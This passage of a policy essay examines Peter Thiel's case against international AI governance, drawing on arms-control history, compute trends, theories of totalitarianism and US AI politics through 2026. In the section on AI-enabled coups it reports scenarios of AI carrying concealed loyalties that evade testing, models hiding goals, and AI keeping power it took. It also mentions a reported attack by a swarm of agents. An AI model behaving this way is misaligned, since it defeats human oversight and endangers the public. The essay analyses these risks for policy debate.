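An Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would run the system. It could act only if its members agreed, and each member could veto decisions by the technical staff. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If one of them started building superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project.

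This arrangement would resemble a cartel of two governments more than a one-world state in Thiel's sense, because two rival powers would have to agree on every important step, and they would have no authority over taxes, religion or anything else unrelated to AI. But their authority over AI would extend everywhere. A small country could fairly object that Washington and Beijing had made a rule for everybody and given themselves the only votes.

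Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The US-China hotline is roughly that kind of step.

### The atomic plans of 1946

The belief that only a world authority can control a dangerous technology has been tested once before. In March 1946 a committee under the American diplomat Dean Acheson released a plan for atomic energy. The public official David Lilienthal led the committee's advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who shaped much of the plan.

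The Acheson-Lilienthal plan started from the view that inspection alone would fail. The same uranium and many of the same plants could be used for power or bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what each government intended. The plan therefore called for an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and own or manage every plant capable of producing bomb fuel. Countries could still do safer work themselves, such as medical research. The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know, and the government would still need perhaps a year to make a weapon.

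In First Things, Thiel and Sam Wolfe cite Oppenheimer's support for world government but do not mention the much narrower plan he helped to write. That plan would have created an international authority to run one industry and left the rest of each country's affairs alone.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to present the plan, took a tougher version to the United Nations in June. He wanted swift punishment for violators and no veto to protect them. Under his version, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later that countries should ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks before discussing controls. He also insisted that the veto stay.

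Each side was asking the other to go first. Stalin also had his own bomb programme and did not want foreigners inspecting Soviet industry. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not pass the Security Council over a Soviet veto, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

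### What governments settled for

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, relies on the inspections that Lilienthal's advisers thought inadequate. The five countries that had tested a bomb by 1967 promised to pursue disarmament, and the others promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspectors. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today.

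The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had serious failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built weapons. North Korea joined, cheated and announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq hid a large programme from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors who were visiting its declared sites, and the agency learned how large only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then drew up an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can decline to sign it. Some of the credit for the treaty's successes also belongs to the United States, which protected South Korea and Taiwan and put heavy pressure on them to abandon their weapons programmes, including by threatening to end that protection.

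The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. By July 2023 they had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit chemical plants as well as military sites. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. No country has ever used this power. Syria joined in 2013, gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and continued to carry out gas attacks. In 2018 Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury.

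The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer without an inspectorate. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals, report their own production, and stop trading the chemicals with countries that stayed out. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay for substitutes. Every UN member has joined, and the world has eliminated nearly all production of these chemicals. Around 2013, factories in eastern China secretly began making one of them again. Scientists detected the new emissions by measuring the air, traced them to the region, and saw them fall after the Chinese authorities acted.

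The ozone treaty is an encouraging precedent for controls on chips because it gave countries a commercial reason to join. But companies soon had affordable substitutes for the banned chemicals, while governments have no harmless substitute for military superiority.

These treaties show that governments can limit a dangerous technology almost everywhere without merging into one state, though not that they can stop every violation. Most people would accept an AI treaty that failed as rarely as the nuclear one if it kept terrorists from getting help with biological weapons. MIRI could not, because Scher and colleagues think everyone could die if even one country built superintelligence. The less failure people tolerate, the more intrusive the enforcement has to be, so Thiel's objection is much stronger against MIRI than against Guterres.

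### When dangerous AI needs fewer chips

Building a nuclear bomb still takes scarce material, much as it did in 1945, but AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. This is the best evidence for Thiel's position, and most of it comes from AI companies and the people who study them.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually overestimated this number. He also wrote that most of the recent growth in capability has come from better algorithms. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a treaty with the same threshold would not cover most of Anthropic's newest models.

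*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, if a treaty prohibits a capability that takes 10^26 operations to produce today, a developer would need 10^26 ÷ 6^*t* operations to produce it after *t* years. The table converts these operations into H100 chips, assuming that each chip runs at half its rated speed for 100 days and costs about $31,000, the 2025 price implied by Scher and colleagues' cost figure for sixteen chips.

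| Years from now | Operations needed | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | about 23,000 | $730 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | about 3,900 | $120 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 650 | $20 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | about 110 | $3.4 million |

At the start, inspectors would be looking for large data centres. A cluster of 23,000 chips uses around 30 megawatts of electricity, as much as about 25,000 American homes, and is hard to hide. Three years later, they would be looking for 110 chips, which would fit in one room. Many universities and ordinary companies have that many. The world has AI computing power equal to about 20 million H100s, according to the research group Epoch AI, so 110 chips would be roughly one in every 180,000. In the fourth year, the cluster would shrink to about 18 chips, close to the size that MIRI's draft would leave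 unmonitored.

The treaty's members could lower the threshold every year, but they would then be monitoring more and more people with no interest in building anything dangerous. Scher and colleagues admit that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. At that point governments would be close to the choice Thiel describes, and to the kind of surveillance Nick Bostrom imagined for bombs anyone could make at home.

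The closest precedent would then be the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans weapons that a fairly small laboratory can produce. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to work on germ weapons.

Efficiency may improve more slowly than the table assumes. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a developer would need almost 900 chips after three years instead of 110. Much of the measured progress also came from a few big changes, most importantly the adoption in 2017 and 2018 of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, argues that the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. If other improvements behave the same way, somebody with a small hidden cluster would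 gain less from them than a large company does.

Running a model also takes computing power. A person who had secretly trained a capable model on 110 chips would need many more to run thousands of copies at once. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Controls on chips would therefore still help somewhat after the training threshold had stopped working, though they would protect people better against a large automated attack than against one person asking for a recipe.

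MIRI's answer to falling costs is to stop the research that causes them. This was easier to imagine in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published their draft, than it is now. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A government can interview ten thousand researchers, but if AI systems do the research, it also has to know what people are asking existing systems to do, which comes much closer to monitoring keystrokes. Scher and colleagues had warned that once an AI could automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people used it as well as how companies trained it, and that this would be more invasive.

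Even very intrusive policing would not require a world government. Nearly every country has joined the 1961 treaty on narcotic drugs, and each enforces it with its own police. Some of those police forces are brutal and drugs remain easy to buy, but no world state has resulted. A ban on AI that people could train in a spare room might turn out much the same way. That would be bad for civil liberties, and it would not satisfy anyone who thinks a single violation could be fatal.

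Thiel's premise is therefore wrong about nearly everything governments are now discussing, and closer to right about a permanent ban on superintelligence that no one could evade. Company audits, incident hotlines and national licences do not require anyone to monitor private computers. A treaty based on chips could also work for a while without such monitoring, but probably only for the few years in which large data centres remain the right place to look for dangerous AI.

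## Does regulation or unregulated AI carry the greater risk of tyranny?

Thiel and his critics both fear a ruler whom nobody can remove. Thiel expects such a ruler to take power through an authority that governments create to control AI. Many researchers think a ruler is at least as likely to take power by controlling the AI itself, and anyone who agrees with them has a reason to want rules. Few of the rules now under discussion would need a world state, but even a modest authority might become more powerful.

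### Why a world tyranny might last

The economist Bryan Caplan made a more careful, non-theological version of Thiel's case. His chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), is about governments that tried to remake human nature as well as stay in power. They killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last very long, which Caplan thinks was largely luck.

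The Nazis fell only because they lost a war. Soviet and Maoist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and it softened after they died because their successors no longer wanted to sacrifice so many lives and so much wealth. Caplan's main explanation is that senior officials could see how much richer and happier people were in freer countries. A regime could shut out the world, as communist Albania did, but then it would fall behind its neighbours in wealth and weapons.

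A totalitarian world state would have neither problem, because its officials would have no better country to compare it with and it could stagnate without losing ground to anyone. Caplan thinks stagnation might even help it survive, because "Avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. His history explains why it would matter that a world state would leave "no outside", as Thiel told the Hoover Institution.

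Caplan expects any world government to begin democratically and grow gradually, much as the European Economic Community became the European Union. He gives the example of a global environmental agency. If it had enough power to do its job, it would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because so much of the economy affects the environment. He does not discuss an AI agency, but one that policed everyday use could gain similar control, since people now use AI in most kinds of work.

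Governments also tend to keep emergency powers, as Robert Higgs argued. Reason's *Donald Trump and Peter Thiel Are Using AI* (2025) gives the example of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that set out after the attacks of September 2001 to build a vast database for tracking terrorists. Congress cut off its funding in 2003 after a public outcry, but the work continued under the code name "basketball", and the National Security Agency absorbed it. The FBI began a secret campaign against the American Communist Party in the 1950s, then extended it to Martin Luther King.

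All this happened in a country with courts, newspapers and an opposition party. But Higgs, whose work Reason cites, found that in the nineteenth century the federal government did not keep growing from one crisis to the next. Congress let the Civil War income tax lapse in 1872, for example. Higgs blames the later growth on a change in what Americans believed about government, so citizens who object strongly enough can sometimes take emergency powers back. Citizens of a world state would have to take them back without help or refuge abroad.

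Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and then last for a thousand more, at 5 per cent. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25 per cent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world state at most a one-in-five chance of appearing. He admits that they are guesses, and he wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility.

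He also conceded that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is "the lesser evil". His warning is about "overblown" fears of doomsday, so its force depends on whether the fears are overblown. Bayesian Investor's review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) sensibly concludes that when would-be totalitarians announce a disaster, people should focus on assessing the disaster accurately.

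Other writers on existential risk count permanent tyranny among the catastrophes they want to prevent. Nick Bostrom included a repressive global regime in his 2002 list of existential risks. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an "unrecoverable dystopia" as a civilisation that survives but is locked into a terrible form (Ord, 2020, *The precipice*). He estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century, including such dystopias, and a one in ten chance of one caused by AI, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

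Caplan recorded in a footnote his disagreement with Bostrom about where such a tyranny would come from. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does. He also thought a country that made a breakthrough in AI might use it to subjugate everyone else. Caplan answered that, with modern communications, no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself long enough to do this.

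### Seizing power without followers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the possibility that Caplan dismissed. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse. In August 1991 a coup by Soviet hardliners failed partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and his colleagues argue that AI could remove this protection once it surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, planning and designing weapons.

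Armed forces might replace soldiers with robots and drones that obey one person, even if no general asked for a disloyal army. During a war scare, a government might rush to deploy machines trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict. The head of state could then order a coup, and the machines might carry it out. A general strike afterwards would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

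A plotter could also hide the loyalty. The head of an AI company might tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and one of them would eventually help build the army's robots. Inspectors who tested the robots before the army bought them might find nothing, because the systems would behave as expected during testing. Researchers have already trained models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, although Forethought judged in April 2025 that slipping a secret loyalty into a major system unnoticed would still be very difficult. Doing so becomes easier as AI takes over the research, and AI has since begun to take it over.

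Plotters may be able to seize power even if the army never adopts AI. Companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and might never release one that excelled at hacking or military research. A few executives or officials could then have abilities that nobody else had. They could hack and take over other people's military machines, or quickly build their own weapons. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept everyone else from intervening, so this group would not have to defeat a whole army.

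This is also the best reply to Caplan. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a rival a few months behind could be far weaker, even if news of a breakthrough spreads within hours. Forethought's researchers add that whoever seized the leading country might then control the rest of the world.

In an interview summarised in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), Davidson distinguishes two kinds of armed takeover from "autocratisation", in which an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on his power. Autocratisation is the most familiar of the three, because elected leaders have done it without AI. A forum discussion of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, adds that an AI with goals of its own could keep the power it took for a plotter, because the plotter has to trust it and has few people left to check on it. The plotter would then have caused the loss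 of control that AI safety advocates fear.

Thiel complained that Solovyov and Benson never explained how one man could take over the world. Davidson and his colleagues describe how AI could make this possible without a frightened public, a treaty or hypnotic speeches. Caplan thinks the old tyrannies ended because later leaders lost faith in their founders' goals. AI could prevent this if it kept pursuing the founder's goals after he died.

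Their argument depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed when they wrote, and they give no overall probability. It is weaker if several companies keep similarly capable AI, because each could use its own to guard against the others. Thiel has some sympathy with the argument. At Oxford in 2023 he said that if cryptocurrency is libertarian, people might as well call AI communist, and that AI was probably the technology he had "the most misgivings about". He meant that AI tends to centralise power, which is the reason his opponents give for regulating it.

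### Rules that spread power and rules that concentrate it

Forethought's researchers want anyone attempting a coup to need the help of people who can refuse, as in the past. They propose that AI companies let independent groups audit their models for secret loyalties, and that the companies share their strongest capabilities with more than one outside body. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers and make sure that no one person can command enough of it to stage a coup. Governments would write much of this into law and contracts.

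They are much more wary of a single national AI project, and advise governments to avoid one unless they need it to reduce other risks. In one of their scenarios, the American government merges the country's most advanced AI work into "Project Prometheus" in 2030. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and has it build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system. When he disagrees with the president about a war, he orders combat robots to surround the White House.

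Thiel could have written that scenario as a warning against regulators. It shows that some government action would make tyranny more likely, and a licensing law could have a milder effect of the same kind if only two or three large companies could afford to comply. But an unregulated market could also shrink to two or three companies because training the largest models costs so much, and then no outsider would have a right to inspect them. Audits and divided military contracts limit power without creating a world authority, so someone who took Thiel's fear seriously should want both.

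Caplan recommends freedom for individuals and heavy scrutiny for government as the safest approach to new technology. He was writing mainly about genetics, where parents would choose different traits for their children, while a government might want everyone docile. The rule suits a person using a chatbot at home but is less useful against a company whose chief executive controls more AI than most governments do. The scrutiny should extend to that executive too.

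### The Palantir objection

When Ross Douthat asked Thiel about Palantir, he imagined a ruler who banned further technological progress but was very pleased with what the company had already done. He wondered whether Thiel, who worried publicly about the Antichrist, might accidentally hasten the Antichrist's arrival. Thiel said that was obviously not what he thought he was doing. Douthat agreed it was unlikely and went back to asking how the world would come to accept permanent authoritarian rule.

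Thiel was asked about accidents but answered about his intentions. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel's Antichrist Lectures Met With Protestors* reports a similar remark from a man in line for the San Francisco lectures, who wanted to know what excuses Thiel would make for Palantir's battlefield work.

Palantir's history raises this question. Its founders started the company in the year Congress closed Total Information Awareness, and they consulted John Poindexter, who had just lost his job running that programme. The CIA's investment fund then invested $2 million. According to Reason, government contracts brought Palantir more than $322 million in the first half of 2025 and supplied over half its revenue. American immigration officers use facial recognition to identify people, and Palantir manages much of the data.

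Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, told Reason that the company was "basically a civil liberties engine from the start". Its software controls which data each official may see and records who looked at what, so that supervisors can catch abuses. Lonsdale said the company does not set the policy. Patrick Eddington, a former CIA analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks Palantir is still responsible for the capabilities it provides.

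Lonsdale's safeguards are useful against a policeman who looks up his ex-wife. They would do little against a ruler who appoints the supervisors, because an audit log protects the public only while somebody is willing and able to act on it.

Caplan's history supports a more surprising defence of Palantir, which is that better surveillance would probably not make a totalitarian state last longer. He thinks it would help the state find dissidents, but jailing a few thousand people a year was already enough to keep a country afraid. The threat came from secret doubters inside the ruling party, and he speculated that brain scans might one day expose them. AI that read every official's messages could expose some of them sooner, so the defence is weaker than it was in 2008.

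Thiel could draw a more principled answer from his idea of the restrainer. Michaelson summarises it as the view that to fight the Antichrist "one must become a bit like him". Farrow thinks Thiel wants America to restrain China even at the risk of becoming more like it. This position is coherent, and many people who worked in Cold War intelligence would recognise it. But if a free country may build dangerous tools to hold off something worse, Thiel cannot object on principle to governments proposing a limited AI inspectorate for the same reason. He would have to argue that the inspectorate is the more dangerous of the two, and he has not made that comparison.

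### Thiel's investments and "The Straussian Moment"

Critics also say the argument serves Thiel's investments. Lichtenberg calls Thiel's Antichrist "a composite portrait of everyone who would constrain his portfolio", and notes that Thiel has backed dozens of AI companies and has attacked regulation on political and economic grounds for thirty years. Cesarale and Pasquinelli suggest the San Francisco lectures were well timed, because investors were then worrying about an AI bubble.

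Thiel does have a financial interest in this debate, but not all of it favors opposing regulation. An international body that tracked chips, electricity use and the movements of researchers would need software very like Palantir's, so an investor who cared only about profit might have welcomed regulation.

The best evidence that Thiel believes what he says is how long he has been interested in these ideas. His interest in Carl Schmitt's restrainer predates PayPal. *The Straussian Moment* (2007), which Thiel wrote for the 2004 seminar, is named after Leo Strauss, a German-American philosopher who thought that wise writers hide their most dangerous ideas. Thiel used Strauss, Schmitt and René Girard to argue that the attacks of September 2001 had exposed a weakness in modern politics, which no longer took account of how violent people are. Unpopular Front's *Thiel, Schmitt, and Spengler* quotes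 his description of the Enlightenment as "intellectual amnesia and slumber".

The essay already contains the outline of the lectures. In it, Thiel recounts Schmitt's fear of an artificial world unity, which the Antichrist would bring about by promising people peace and security. No government was then proposing to regulate AI, so Thiel cannot have adopted the idea to escape AI rules. In *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism*, Botz-Bornstein also finds many of the lectures' themes in the essay and says that Thiel deliberately left its conclusion open.

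However, Thiel's critics can also use the essay against him. In it he complained that America's checks and balances paralyse political action. In a passage quoted by Hammond (2021), he recommended Echelon, a secret electronic eavesdropping network run by the United States and its closest allies, over the endless debates of the United Nations. Thiel feared a world united by promises of peace in 2004, but he was willing to see it pacified by secret surveillance that voters could not control. He still has that fear, but has since said little about the proposal.

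None of this shows whether the argument is sound. People often profit from beliefs they sincerely hold, and the other side has interests too. Safety groups raise money by warning of disaster, and a large AI company may welcome rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take his word for something, such as Thiel's estimate of a 60 per cent chance of an unjust peace, and much less when they can check the reasoning themselves. Caplan, an economics professor who does not own a surveillance company, reached a similar conclusion about world government, and critics would still have to answer his argument if Thiel had no financial interest in the question.

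### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the world must choose between strict global limits on AI and none. Each path carries some chance of a catastrophe, such as extinction, and some chance of a lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the better path is the one with the lower combined chance of them, and each side would have to believe that its preferred path meets this condition.

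The numbers below are illustrative. The 10 per cent in the first two rows is Ord's estimate. The rest are invented and assume that strict limits would prevent 60 per cent of catastrophes. The "tipping point" is the chance of tyranny under global limits at which having limits and having none are equally bad. If the chance is higher than that, having no limits is better.

| What the person fears | Catastrophe, no limits | Catastrophe, strict limits | Tyranny, no limits | Tipping point | Tipping point if tyranny is twice as bad |
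|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI and coups | 10% | 4% | 3% | 9% | 6% |
| Runaway AI only | 10% | 4% | 0% | 6% | 3% |
| Mainly coups | 1% | 0.4% | 3% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Neither very much | 1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

In the first row, the total risk without limits is 13 per cent. Strict limits carry a 4 per cent risk of catastrophe, so they reduce the total risk only if their risk of tyranny is below 9 per cent. Thiel compares AI to the internet of the late 1990s and expects tyranny to come from regulators. His view is closest to the last row, where even a 1 per cent chance of tyranny is enough to reject the limits. He also doubts that a world state would prevent catastrophe. If it did nothing to reduce that risk, the tipping point in the first row would fall from 9 per cent to 3.

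If a single world government has a 25 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, as Caplan estimates, global limits would need about a 36 per cent chance of producing such a government to reach the tipping point in the first row, and a little over 2 per cent in the last. The comparison is loose because Caplan was thinking about a thousand years and Ord about one century, but it shows why people who disagree about the danger of AI can reach opposite conclusions about the same treaty.

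There are also options between the extremes in the table. Suppose national laws, audits and a modest treaty left a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe and, by making coups harder, cut the chance of tyranny to 2 per cent. The person in the first row would prefer that total risk of 9 per cent to having no limits, and would choose strict global limits only if they kept the chance of tyranny below 5 per cent.

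## The argument's place in American fights over AI policy

The Trump administration agrees with Thiel that no international body should govern AI. Its officials defend that position with arguments about China, growth and national sovereignty. No evidence has emerged that Thiel's religious case decided a vote, an executive order or a diplomatic position. Vice President JD Vance and a few conservative broadcasters also discuss AI and the end times together, but they mostly see the danger in the technology rather than, as Thiel does, in the people who want to restrain it.

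### The United States and global governance

In February 2025 Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, went further on 24 September, when he told the UN Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control." He named "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that he said hold the technology back.

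Kratsios spoke at the Security Council two days after the San Francisco lecture in which Thiel described the "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He knows Thiel well and was chief of staff at Thiel's investment company before joining the first Trump administration, so Thiel's influence is plausible. But in 2019 Kratsios helped bring the United States into the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The principles are not binding, but someone who thought shared standards led to a one-world state would probably have stayed out. In his speech he appealed to national sovereignty, as American conservatives have done at the UN for decades.

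The administration did not oppose every worldwide scheme either. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that he wanted to lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify that countries were complying. Anyone who regarded global monitoring as the Antichrist's method would have objected to this plan.

The American position has since hardened. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, although the panel can only write reports. In September the leaders of more than twenty countries called for binding safety measures. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial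 intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

Part of that speech resembles Thiel's lectures. Trump said the people now predicting that AI would kill everyone were the same people who had predicted death from global warming, much as Thiel puts Eliezer Yudkowsky and Greta Thunberg on one list. In the longer transcription in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Trump then moved on to the investigations of his dealings with Russia and Ukraine, and to open borders. He was complaining about old political enemies, and nothing in the transcribed passage is religious.

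Trump was also willing to deal with China directly, as he did that month when he met Xi Jinping. The administration objects to bodies it cannot control, but it objects much less to bargains between great powers.

David Sacks, the investor who became Trump's AI adviser at the start of his second term, has been harsher about AI safety advocates themselves. In August 2025 he wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", because the advocates had predicted that one company's AI would pull far ahead of its competitors', and none had. Two months later he accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to obtain regulations that would hurt start-ups. He has also said people should worry less about the Terminator than about George Orwell's *1984*, meaning governments that use AI to watch and mislead their citizens.

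Sacks and Thiel wrote a book together in 1995 and later worked together at PayPal. Sacks's fear of an Orwellian government is close to Thiel's fear of a one-world state, but without the theology. He may have got the idea from Thiel or from Orwell.

### The fight over state AI laws

The longest American dispute about AI has been over preemption. On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed Trump's main tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214. The bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause to deny some federal broadband money to states that regulated AI. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned it and moved to delete the clause. The Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July.

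Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the clause. The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was, because Cruz and other supporters voted for deletion once they knew they had lost.

The clause failed because Republicans disagreed about it. Blackburn wanted to protect children online and to preserve a Tennessee law that stops people from using AI to imitate singers' voices. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed the clause, as did Steve Bannon on his broadcasts. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for the House bill without knowing it contained the clause, and said she would have voted no if she had known. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and sixteen other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to defend the states' right to legislate.

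Supporters warned about fifty different laws and about losing to China. No prominent participant on either side appears to have mentioned the Antichrist, and Thiel does not seem to have campaigned for or against the clause.

Thiel's argument would not have helped the supporters of preemption much. He values the freedom of someone who dislikes California's taxes to move to Texas, and preemption removes that kind of choice by letting only Washington set the rules. A defender of preemption could answer that a company cannot easily build a separate model for each state, so a strict law in California may end up governing Texans too. That is a reasonable point about federalism, but it does not depend on any view about world government.

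In November 2025 Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. They dropped the idea after thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties objected and Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, called it a subsidy to big technology companies. Trump then wrote online that "there must be only One Rulebook" for AI, and on 11 December he signed an executive order. The order is the main subject of *AI Safety Newsletter #67* from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group in San Francisco.

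With the order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome, and again threatened to withhold broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would replace the states' rules but leave state child-safety laws alone. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the state laws remain in force unless a court or Congress acts.

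The administration also opposed AI regulation proposed by a Republican. In February 2026 the White House told Utah legislators that it was categorically opposed to a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican who used to work at Google. The bill, which did not pass, would have made large AI developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes and protecting children. Utah is one of the most religious states in the country, and the officials who wanted the bill dropped could have tried a religious argument if they had thought it would work.

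In March the White House published an outline of the preemption law it wanted. In June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an AI bill. The newsletter Transformer covered the bill under the headline *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

In May, Sacks and others stopped an earlier draft of President Trump's order on advanced AI, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #170*. In June, Trump signed a version that let developers volunteer their most advanced models for government evaluation and give officials early access. According to Transformer, senior officials had also reportedly discussed the government taking shares in the large AI companies, and Sam Altman had suggested that OpenAI might give some up voluntarily.

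Anyone who shares Thiel's fears ought to find that discussion alarming. A government that owned part of every major AI company would have far more power over the technology than a regulator who reads safety reports. It could also gain that power without a treaty, a world body or a frightened public.

The states, meanwhile, kept legislating. California had passed a law in September 2025 requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed in December with the RAISE Act. According to thezvi, a similar Illinois bill, which added outside audits, was awaiting signature in May 2026. Mills (2026), in *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*, reported in September that California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were pressing ahead despite the December order.

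### September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay asking the AI industry to slow down. According to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026), his two main reasons were that AI was getting better at building its own successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

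Altman agreed the same weekend, although the agents had been his company's. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that companies would need the government's help with international coordination. Elon Musk also backed the call. Some of their employees had made a similar request. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, counted about 1,337 signatures on a statement asking the American government to help pace AI progress. The signatories included senior people from all the major Western laboratories.

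On Sunday, Trump responded to the calls for an AI slowdown from his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland. He said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He thought America was about a year ahead of China.

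On Monday Trump posted repeatedly about AI on Truth Social. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" and said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes a post in which he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that could bankrupt them. Vance and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, supported Trump, while Democrats called on Congress to act.

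Trump's question was fair, and it has several possible answers, none of which he discussed. The executives might be sincere. They might want rules that burden smaller competitors, as Sacks believes. Or each might want to slow down but be unable to do it alone, in which case only a rule that binds everybody would help.

The weekend partly bore out Thiel's prediction. He had argued that fear of a catastrophe would lead capable and well-meaning people to ask for control across borders, and within two months of the attack on Hugging Face, the head of OpenAI was asking for international coordination. But Thiel also expects frightened people to get what they ask for. Instead, the most powerful politician in the world laughed at the fear and promised to do the opposite, partly because of China. Great-power rivalry was blocking international control of AI in September 2026, as it had blocked international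 control of the atomic bomb in 1946.

Trump offered himself as the alternative to regulation. He wrote that "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. ABC News noted that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. The administration therefore does restrain AI companies, but through decisions by Trump and his officials rather than a general law. Thiel has spent years warning about a ruler whom nothing can check, so he might be expected to comment on this, but his reported remarks in Nashville two weeks later were about Barack Obama and the pope.

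### Thiel against the AI companies

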